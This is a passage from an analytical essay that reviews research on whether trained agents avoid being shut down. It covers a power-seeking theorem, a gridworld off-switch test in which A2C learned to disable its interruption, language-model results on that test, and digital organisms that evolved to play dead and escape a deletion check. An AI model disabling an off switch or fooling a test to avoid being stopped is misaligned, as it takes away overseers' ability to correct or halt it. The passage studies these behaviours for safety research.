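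In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask which goals an agent acquires in training, and consider every goal that fits what it did there. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent acquires one of the fitting goals at random, then put it in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on.

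The proof also uses swaps. Suppose a goal that fits the training record makes shutting down the best choice. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it could return to some other state again and again. Swapping the rewards of those two states makes carrying on the better choice. The new goal still fits the training record, because the agent visited neither state in training. If n states can be swapped with shutdown in this way, carrying on is the better choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals, or at least 90% when n is nine.

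A state serves for this purpose only if the expected number of visits to it, discounted by γ for each step of delay, is greater than 1. If the agent arrives on the fifth step and stays, the discounted number of visits is

γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ)

This is about 96 for γ = 0.99 but only 0.125 for γ = 0.5, so the argument holds only if the discount factor is close to 1.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. Their result depends heavily on the assumption about negative rewards, since Martin and colleagues proved that the preference reverses when every reward is negative.

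The trained agents in the table don't test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which concerns entirely new situations. The agents stalled in situations they had met in training, where stalling had already worked.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises a broader doubt about such results. A proof that needs substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment gives only limited support to the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. The theory also makes no prediction in the many situations where no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others. Predictions should be better, according to the paper, for agents with a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, but a player choosing between a lost game and a paused one is far from having such a chance.

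### An off switch on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) directly tests whether agents learn to prevent an interruption. The agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One square in the corridor stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but the route to the goal past the button is longer.

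If the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12, an agent that ignores the button scores 42 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −29. An agent that presses it scores 38 every time. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they also kept a hidden score that counts only uninterrupted episodes. The direct route does better on that measure, 42 to 38.

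Of two algorithms trained with the same reward, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including interruptions, so it estimates a low value for the direct route. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning and can learn the value of an action from steps that something else chose for it. This worked only because the experimenters changed the program to record the action that the interruption forced on the agent, "up", instead of the one it had picked, "left". Interruptions then did not affect its estimate for going left.

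The experimenters trained each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results don't show how reliably A2C learns to press the button. Interruption in this test is harsher than an ordinary ending because the agent keeps losing points while it is stuck. Leike and colleagues add that when being switched off is worth 0, an agent may prevent it or seek it, depending on the return it expects.

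In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the test to four language models from 2025 without training them on it. They gave the models the grid as text and told them which symbol was theirs and which moves they could make, but didn't describe the goal or the rewards. Episodes ended after 50 steps. The table gives averages over 100 episodes.

| Model | Visible score | Hidden score |
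|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

A model that pressed the button every time would have scored about 38 on both measures, so none of them pressed it regularly. GPT-4.1-mini scored close to −50, which is the score for never reaching the goal. The last model's hidden score is near the maximum, as it would be if the model accepted interruption. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked straight into the square and, once stopped, concluded that it had picked the item up. They also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other grid worlds.

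### Self-protection or a response to the score

An agent can protect itself without wanting to survive. Murphy's program prevented "game over" although it had no representation of its own survival, and A2C disabled an off switch although it was not built to resist interruption. Someone who needs to stop a machine cares more about whether the switch works than why the machine disabled it. If continuing to run helps an agent achieve many different goals, as the theorems suggest, then stalling in games is an early and harmless example of something more capable agents could do in more serious settings.

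The digital organisms on Krakovna's list are perhaps the best example of this. A researcher wanted to limit how fast they replicated, so the software tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and play dead. When the researcher randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some escaped deletion. However, selection in an evolving population favours remaining in the population, so changing the score could not separate self-protection from pursuit of the score.

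In reinforcement learning, agents behave differently when researchers change the reward. The imitation agents prolonged their episodes or cut them short depending on the sign of the reward, and the Road Runner agent died on purpose for points. An agent with a fixed tendency to avoid being ended should have kept playing in all of these cases. Behaviour also depends on the learning method, since both algorithms in the interruption test had the same reward and only one of them pressed the button.

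The evidence from games therefore counts against a built-in drive to survive. It counts much less against Bostrom's claim, which is about incentives, since an agent that follows its reward will also resist being stopped whenever it expects to gain by continuing. It is still disputed how often the objectives that people actually give to agents have that effect. Krakovna's list can't settle this because it doesn't include the total number of agents from which its cases were drawn, and the theorems can't because they count reward functions whether or not anyone would use them. An agent that avoided the end in an unfamiliar situation, even though delay had never been rewarded in training, would be stronger evidence for a general tendency, but none of the cases in the table shows this.
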